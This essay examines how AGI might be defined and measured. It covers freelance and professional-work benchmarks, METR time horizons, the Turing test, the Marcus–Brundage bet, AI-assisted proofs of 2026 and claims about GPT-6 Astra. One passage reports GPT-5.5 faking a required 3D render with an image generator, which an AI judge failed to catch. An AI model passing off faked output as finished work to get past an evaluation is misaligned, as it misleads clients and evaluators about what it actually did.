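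"Outperform humans" could mean doing better than the average worker, the person a firm would otherwise hire, or the best in the profession. This standard is stricter than Nilsson's test, which requires only acceptable work, and on a literal reading, matching humans isn't enough. The Charter also doesn't specify whether a system outperforms people if its work is slightly worse but costs a hundredth as much.

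Whether a system does "most" work depends on whether work is measured by wages or hours. If office work accounts for 55% of a country's wages but 40% of its working hours, a system that did all the office work and nothing else would do most of the country's work by wages but less than half by hours. The Charter doesn't exclude physical work, so care work, building and cooking all belong in the total.

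Falling prices can hide AI's progress when it is measured by the share of valuable work AI can do. Firms once employed people called computers to do arithmetic. Machines now do far more of it, but so cheaply that it accounts for almost none of the economy's wages. If the price of every task falls this way once AI masters it, most of the work that is still valuable will always be work AI can't do, however capable it becomes. Fixing the list of jobs and their prices at a particular date solves this, although the list slowly becomes outdated.

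### Real freelance projects

The measurement closest to Nilsson's test is the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought old work samples from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and elsewhere. Each of the 240 projects includes a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

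Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, teamwork, projects that require talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leans towards design, video, audio and 3D models, because judges must be able to assess the results by eye or ear.

Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the majority says yes. The researchers tried detailed marking schemes first, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

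The judges in the 2025 study agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than the figure suggests, because nearly all the work failed. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, since 0.975² + 0.025² is about 0.95. If they each passed 41% at random, they would agree only about half the time, so agreement on recent models' work would be more informative.

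| Results published | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, the best of six AI agents | 2.5% |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

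The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, instead gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%, which was its score on the first 218 projects. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls had interrupted the test, and the score would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all 22 remaining projects.

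In 2025 the failures were often crude. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and almost 18% of the deliverables had corrupted or unusable files. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were cheaper than average and made up only 1.2% of the total value, or $1,720 out of $143,991.

Better test conditions explain part of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized drafts until it approved one. Their budget was usually $50 per project, but Fable 5 had $150 because it costs more for the same amount of text. At $150, its work would cost nearly as much as the median freelancer's.

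The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. It calibrated the agent on older models, but the agent then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that should have been rendered from its 3D model. A judge could catch this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, and agents are still poor at operating 3D software. The AI judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them.

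### Blind comparisons by professionals

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts from the whole economy instead of a marketplace. It covers 44 occupations, from lawyers to customer service staff. These are the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

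Other professionals in the same occupation then compare a model's work with a person's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour. The test isn't perfectly blind, since models have recognizable styles and the output of xAI's model Grok occasionally included its name. The judgments also depend partly on taste, and two professionals agree only 71% of the time.

In the first results, from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, producing work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, and in April OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. These figures include ties. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties, and only the wins would count as outperforming people on a literal reading of the Charter.

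GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both supposed to measure economically valuable work, but the best score on the index in February was only about 4%, lower than on GDPval. Brand and Burnham attribute the difference to the index's longer projects and to models' weakness with images, sound and video. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. Anyone who says that AI can do a certain percentage of paid work therefore needs to say which work they sampled.

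GDPval also shows why autonomy matters so much. Suppose a professional lets a model try a task, reviews the result and does the task again from scratch if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time a person needs to review its work, *H* is the time a person needs to do the task, and *w* is the chance that the model's work is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues found that *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and succeeded 39% of the time, so *T* is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 works 90 times as fast as a person, but using it this way saves only 11% of the time.

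The model saves time only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is about 28% at GPT-5's speed. The older GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, slowed people down. The formula also leaves out the consequences of mistakes the reviewer misses. Professionals who examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

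### How long a task a model can finish

The research organization METR measures the difficulty of work by how long it takes people. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have a model attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which may be only minutes on a task that takes a person five hours.

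To find the horizon, METR fits a curve that one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability of success to 80% gives $(t/h)^k = 1/4$, so the 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/k}$, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when *k* is 1 and a smaller fraction when *k* is lower.

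| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |

In the estimates METR first published, the 50% horizon more than doubled between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. The newer model was better at long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones. An employer would care about both, and many jobs require far more than 80% reliability.

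The method gives imprecise estimates for the strongest models because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge them. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a range of 6 to 98 hours.

A time horizon also works only where longer tasks are harder for machines. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. On the Remote Labor Index, though, the Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall as projects got longer. Models couldn't transcribe music or try out a real-time video game, which a professional can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. A horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much other work in the economy a model can do.

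### The 100-billion-dollar threshold

For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on OpenAI's definition of AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and billions more later, in return for rights to use what the company built. Those rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. OpenAI could therefore gain by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft had reason to dispute any declaration.

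In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition of AGI the year before. Under this definition, OpenAI would achieve AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

Profit is a poor measure of ability, though two companies might choose a profit threshold partly because profit can be defined more precisely than intelligence. If three companies built equally capable systems, competition could push prices down until none of them made $100 billion. A single company with a much less capable product and no competitors might make that much.

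The companies replaced this arrangement in October 2025. Under the new agreement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel did so. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. The companies amended the agreement in April 2026, and OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, up to a cap, whatever its technology achieves.

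That month OpenAI also published new principles, which stress AGI less than the Charter does, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). OpenAI says in *Our principles* that it must be prepared to change its positions as it learns more.

### Practising for paid work

Paid work is harder to cram for than an exam because a client can reject a design for reasons nobody wrote down beforehand. Mazeika and colleagues also keep 230 of their 240 projects private. The gap between models' medical exam scores and their usefulness to people with symptoms is a good reason to test work directly.

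Developers can still train models on work of the same kind. OpenAI has released 220 GDPval tasks along with an automated grader, and says it gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments". This suits customers, who want a system that has practised the work they are paying for. But, as with the ARC puzzles, practice makes a high score weaker evidence of how well the system will do unfamiliar work.

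### Assignments and jobs

Both benchmarks test single assignments in which the model receives everything it needs at the start, but real jobs rarely work that way. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. Neither benchmark gives a model credit for asking a good question, since nobody is there to answer.

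Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to change jobs more than eliminate them. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. Epoch AI, where Burnham works, has since tried six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although the two models in the title had the highest scores on its index of general capability. One research group's tasks are a small sample, but the models were judged against an actual employer's needs.

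### Price, law and unpaid work

A system may be able to do a job but not be used for it. The law may require a licensed doctor to sign a prescription, a firm may take years to reorganize around a new tool, or a person may be cheaper. Nilsson's test and the Charter, read literally, are about what machines can do, so these barriers don't affect whether a system qualifies. But they can make AGI much harder to detect from profits or employment figures.

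Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue for a different benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, partly on the grounds of price. They say many tasks already aren't worth the cost of a model like Fable 5.2, so testers should concentrate on fields where the best models will have the most impact. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the commercial value of the best models, but it makes the benchmark less suited to judging generality, because it removes fields where a broad but expensive system might have shown its breadth.

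The paid-work criterion also leaves out abilities that people use every day without pay. Childcare counts as economically valuable work when someone does it for a living, but not when a parent does it at home, even though the abilities are the same. A definition of intelligence shouldn't depend on whether someone is paid, though a definition meant to warn about unemployment probably should.

### Many narrow systems

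The most serious weakness of paid work as a criterion for *general* intelligence is that a collection of narrow programs could meet it, a problem Nilsson tried to guard against. Suppose a company builds 1,000 programs that cannot learn, each of which does one job better than people do. If those jobs make up most of the economy, the collection satisfies the Charter's wording, even though the company has to build another program whenever a new occupation appears.

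Mazeika and colleagues discuss a historical example of this problem. When electronic calculators took over the work of human computers, those people had the general abilities to retrain for jobs that calculators couldn't do, while the calculators had no such abilities. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI which automated all current remote work, without having been fitted too closely to those particular jobs, would probably have enough general ability to take on new jobs as they arose. That is plausible for a single model that does thousands of different jobs, since training it separately for each would be very laborious. But the conclusion depends on the AI not having been fitted too closely to current jobs, which can't be determined from the automation rate.

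A better employment test would use jobs that didn't exist when the developers finished training the system. It would give the system the same instruction and practice as a new employee and measure how soon its work became acceptable. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index instead measure the quality of one finished piece of work, with no training period and no second assignment to show what the system had learned from the first.

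## Single decisive tests: conversation, everyday tasks and discovery

Many people want to know whether AGI has arrived without observing a system for months. For decades, researchers have looked for a single feat so demanding that only a general intelligence could perform it. Suggestions include holding a conversation, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and rediscovering general relativity.

A single decisive test doesn't have to sample every ability, but it relies on the assumption that no narrow system could pass it. In the Bayes calculation for the bar exam, a pass hardly changed a 10% probability of generality, because 90% of non-general systems passed too. If only 1% of them could pass, a pass would raise the probability to 91%. Failing such a test may be only weak evidence against generality, since almost nobody could have discovered general relativity and we still consider people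 generally intelligent.

### Conversation

Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950. In its standard form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and then decides which is the person. The interrogator can ask about nearly anything, so the machine seems to need broad knowledge. Turing argued that if we couldn't tell the two apart, we would have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

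In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass a conversation test without any intelligence. It stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a given length and looks up the right one. Nobody could build it, because it would have to store too many replies. English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so there are about $2^{300}$, or $10^{90}$, plausible messages of 300 characters, and only about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Block's machine shows that passing doesn't logically require intelligence, but it leaves open whether any narrow system that people could build would pass.

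Early trials had mixed results. According to Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Turing*, judges in a 2023 experiment took GPT-4 for a human in 41% of games, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 27%. They recognized real people only 63% of the time. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), GPT-4 was judged human 54% of the time, but each interrogator talked to only one partner, so they could not compare GPT-4 directly with a human.

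Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the harder, three-party version of the test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Interrogators chatted with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The software delayed the AI's replies to imitate the time a person takes to read and type.

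Some models received only brief instructions and background information. Others also had to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't know much about the world. The table shows how often interrogators chose each AI over the real person.

| AI | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
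| Llama 3.1 with the character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so interrogators found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the humans when it was playing a character. Turing's prediction was weaker: by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 met that standard overall even when they weren't playing a character.

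Passing the test persuaded few people that these models had general intelligence, partly because of how the interrogators used their five minutes. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human, so the character's ignorance helped the models seem human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is and does not directly measure intelligence.

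They don't think simple tricks can explain the whole result, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in every game it won. This is a good answer to the objection that the judges were merely careless, since careless judges would have picked the model in about 50% of games. But the median game lasted only eight messages, and a person chatting about their weekend has little chance to do anything a language model can't imitate. If the person and the model both had to help with a project for a week, the judge would learn much more about their memory and judgement.

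### Coffee and a university degree

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested testing whether a machine can enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the coffee, the water, a mug and the coffee maker, and work out how to use them. Most adults could do this easily. A robot would need to combine vision, movement and common sense in a kitchen that nobody had prepared for it.

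The weakness of the coffee test is that the task is always making coffee. A company could train a robot in thousands of kitchens until it could make coffee in nearly any new one, and the robot might still be unable to change a bed. The test would be better if the company didn't learn the chore until the robot was in the house.

In Ben Goertzel's robot student test, a machine enrols at a university, takes the same courses as other students and earns a degree. The test covers many subjects and lasts for years, so a machine is unlikely to pass it with a single trick. How much it adds to ordinary exams depends on the degree. A degree graded entirely on essays and written exams would mostly repeat tests that language models already do well on, while one with laboratory work, group projects and a dissertation would also test physical skill, cooperation and lasting memory.

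The AGI Society includes both proposals and Nilsson's employment test in its comparison of tests for general intelligence, and says that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, replaced the single feat with a list. In December 2024 they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They agreed that eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, divide the tasks into three levels:

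| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
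| The most able people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The first two levels contain only six tasks, so a system needs at least two from the last level to reach eight. Very few people could do that, which supports Forrester's complaint that parts of the list look more like a test for superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

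They also tried to exclude collections of narrow programs, so ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. But developers may adapt a system to each task, using roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. At that rate, eight tasks would take one person about a year and a half. The list therefore mainly tests breadth, and only the video game task directly requires fast learning.

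Expectations at first favoured Marcus. *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. An early forecast in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, gave him an 83% chance of winning.

A panel of judges will decide the bet, and may take months after the deadline to do so. In late 2026 the evidence is strongest for converting proofs into computer-checkable form. Under the bet's clarified terms, a system would have to convert all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, each relying only on results already in formal libraries. AI systems have written computer-checked proofs much longer than those conversions would require, though writing their own proofs is a slightly different task from translating someone else's.

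GPT-6 Astra's performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games is good evidence for the video game task, but those games are turn-based, and the task covers "almost any" video game, including fast three-dimensional ones. The legal task is harder to judge. Courts keep finding invented cases in briefs, but most of those briefs come from people using AI carelessly, and the bet is about what the best systems can do. Whether the book and screenplay count as prize-quality will depend on the judges' taste.

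### Tests of originality

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could not originate anything. In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned this claim into the Lovelace test. A machine passes if it produces something, such as a story or a proof, that its designers can't explain by how they built it.

The test made more sense for programs that people wrote line by line. The designers of a language model usually can't explain in detail how it produced a given sentence, even a dull or mistaken one. The test therefore measures the designers' understanding at least as much as the machine's originality. A model could pass with a bad limerick, then fail with the same limerick if researchers later learned to trace how the model wrote it.

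Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a more concrete test, which is to train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

Unlike most tests of originality, this one has a known answer, so graders can check the model's theory against a century of physics. It also avoids contamination in principle, because the training data ends before the answer existed, but in practice one modern footnote in a scanned journal could reveal it. The prompt could also reveal much of the discovery, for example by telling the model to look for a theory of gravity based on curved spacetime.

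The choice of date also matters because the model would start with some of the best clues. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. If the model succeeded, we would know that it could do exceptional theoretical physics, but we would still have to test whether it could follow a film or run a shop.

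### The proofs of 2026

While Hassabis's test remained a proposal, AI systems began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the greatest successes until August were answers to problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed. The results that autumn went well beyond these.

| 2026 | Result | Who or what produced it |
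|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős unit distance conjecture | An OpenAI language model |
| September | Navier–Stokes, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down | An internal OpenAI model |
| October | 372 open problems, solved fully or in part | An OpenAI model |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | The mathematician Levent Alpöge with Anthropic's Claude |

For the October release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on 372 of them, roughly one in eleven. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and they estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

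The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to the complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that wherever the extended function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of *s* is ½. The positions of the zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size.

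Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled and proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted it.

By early December, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, considers this unprecedented in the history of science. Counterexamples, which can take more persistence than insight to find, made up only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, according to Leech and colleagues.

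These results contradicted some recent expert opinion. The mathematician Daniel Litt had told Epoch AI in an interview that models had "not really succeeded" at problems that required creativity. In October his colleague Roman Sauer found that OpenAI's model had used one of his own favourite techniques to solve two very different problems. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

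### Answering a question and inventing one

Hassabis doesn't think solving a conjecture is enough for AGI. He wants a system to produce groundbreaking conjectures of its own, according to Heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*. Someone working on the Riemann hypothesis has a precise goal, a way to tell when they have reached it and 167 years of evidence that it is worth the effort, while a scientist who invents a new question has none of these.

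But hard proofs often require new theory. In the 1830s Évariste Galois laid the foundations of group theory, now a large part of algebra, while working out which polynomial equations can be solved using arithmetic and roots. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

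General relativity was also partly an answer to an existing question, since physicists knew that Newton's theory of gravity conflicted with special relativity. Einstein had to choose this problem to work on and then find the concepts to solve it. The AI proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that AI can find the concepts to solve a problem, but much weaker evidence that it can choose which problem to work on.

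It is hard to say how much of the Riemann proof was Claude's. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. By this account, a person chose the direction and the model did much of the inventing. Most of the October results involved less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that most came from a single prompt, though people still supplied the problems.

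Mathematicians also don't know yet whether the Riemann proof contains a new theory in Galois's sense. Torres notes that Lean's checks establish the result without explaining it, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in OpenAI's October papers, they would use them to do all sorts of new things. Such uses would be good evidence that the models had invented more than individual answers.

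A good question takes much longer to recognize than a correct proof. Lean users checked the Riemann proof in a day, but it can take decades to find out whether a new conjecture or theory was worth pursuing. It is therefore unclear whether models are worse at inventing questions or people have not yet had time to notice the good ones. Hassabis's test avoids this delay because physicists already know that general relativity was worth pursuing. ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to test invention, will need another way to avoid it.

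### One feat at a time, or one model for all of them

Chess, Go and conversation each seemed a plausible test of general intelligence until a machine succeeded at it. People had assumed, as with the bar exam, that a machine with one of these skills would also have the abilities that usually accompany it in people. Deep Blue and AlphaGo could do nothing outside their games. Seven months after Jones and Bergen published their trial, the best AI agent still failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

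Mathematics may be another case of this. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. If so, models could solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The pattern is a good reason to distrust the next proposed test, but a slightly weaker one than it looks. Machines succeed first at the feats that best suit narrow methods, so the failure of early tests doesn't show that every remaining test is equally weak. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, makes a related point about the Riemann hypothesis. With earlier problems, one could ask whether AI was solving the famous ones that happened to be easy for it, but people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

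A stronger reply is that the old champions were separate machines, while a current language model can hold a conversation, write a program, learn an unfamiliar game and prove a theorem. Each success might have its own narrow explanation, but together these explanations become less believable as one model succeeds at more tasks. If a narrow system had a 50% chance of performing each of four unrelated feats, it would have about a 6% chance of performing all four.

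But the feats are related, because programs, puzzle games and proofs all give a developer a quick, definite signal of success to train on. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, ten more successes of this kind would add less to the case for generality than one success at something slow or difficult to check, such as raising a child or running a school.

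The reply also depends on one model having achieved all the successes. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an OpenAI model more capable than GPT-6 Astra solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to formalize and verify that proof. AGI Society points out that when several systems each show a different ability, no single system necessarily has them all.

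## One model judged by each definition: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within four days OpenAI's president and the head of its main chip supplier had both linked the model to the arrival of AGI. Testers have studied Astra more closely than most models, which makes it a good test case for the criteria described so far. The criteria lead to different conclusions about whether it is AGI. Astra learns unfamiliar games about as well as people do, but it falls well short on paid work, and several of the tests that might settle whether it is general have never been run on it.

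### What the executives said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch briefing that people might one day look back on Astra as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Under the October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, an independent panel would have had to verify a formal declaration, but Brockman's remarks at the briefing needed no approval.

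On 6 September Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, posted the words "AGI has arrived". According to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips, and another 400,000 were on the way. The post was Huang's second such declaration of the year (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). In March he had cited the popularity of AI agents. Every leading model then scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so anyone who thinks AGI requires fast learning would have rejected the March claim.

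Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, so no result could prove either of them wrong. Both also run companies that gain when customers and investors believe in AGI. That is a good reason to ask them for evidence, but it doesn't suggest that they are mistaken.

### The replies

On the day of the launch, Gary Marcus accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that the model seemed to be a genuine advance. He was especially pleased that it wrote down explicit symbolic models of the ARC-AGI-3 games, an approach he had promoted for nearly a decade. But he didn't consider success on the games proof of AGI. He thought the key question was how robust the ability was, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

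Marcus was harsher about Huang's post. Forrester quotes him as saying it offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Huang gave no evidence, although plenty existed, including ARC Prize's independent tests. The missing definition was the bigger problem, because without one nobody could tell which evidence mattered.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told ACS he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such failures would count against AGI only under a definition that allows no gaps. Morris and colleagues require a system to do most cognitive tasks, so it could fail at a few things that children find easy and still qualify.

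Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by, so she doesn't believe it has achieved AGI. This is a better argument for withholding judgement than for answering no. Johnson also asked what OpenAI means by describing AGI as "generally smarter than humans". The phrase doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what tools and memory the system may use.

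### How to read the uneven scores

On 10 September AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The scores varied widely. The table adds figures from OpenAI's launch announcement for two other models.

| Test | What it involves | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
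| OSWorld 2.0 | Using ordinary computer software to complete tasks | 72.6% | 65.7% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming through typed commands | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Very hard academic questions | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Automating professional work | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

These percentages depend partly on how hard each test is, so they can't establish that Astra is brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at office work, though it may be. A student who gets 98% in a spelling test and 41% in a physics olympiad isn't necessarily better at spelling than at physics. OpenAI's table has no human scores, so readers can't tell from it whether an office worker would score higher than Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench. The OSWorld figure also includes partial credit, so Astra didn't necessarily finish 72.6% of the tasks.

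Comparisons between models on the same test are more informative. Astra more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on AutomationBench, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beat Astra on Humanity's Last Exam. Fable 5.1 also led by 65.7 to 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. If Astra's breadth makes it an AGI, Fable 5.1 has a strong claim to be one too. Brockman and Huang credited Astra with the arrival of AGI, but on this evidence several models would share the credit.

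### Each criterion in turn

| Criterion | Evidence on Astra | Verdict | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Strong results in mathematics, science, programming and computer use | Broad, and plausibly "Competent" on Morris and colleagues' levels, but probably below 100% on the AGI Score | An official AGI Score; comparisons with skilled people; tests of lasting memory |
| Learning from few examples | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Met for short games with fixed rules | Learning that lasts; messier tasks; a full account of the training data |
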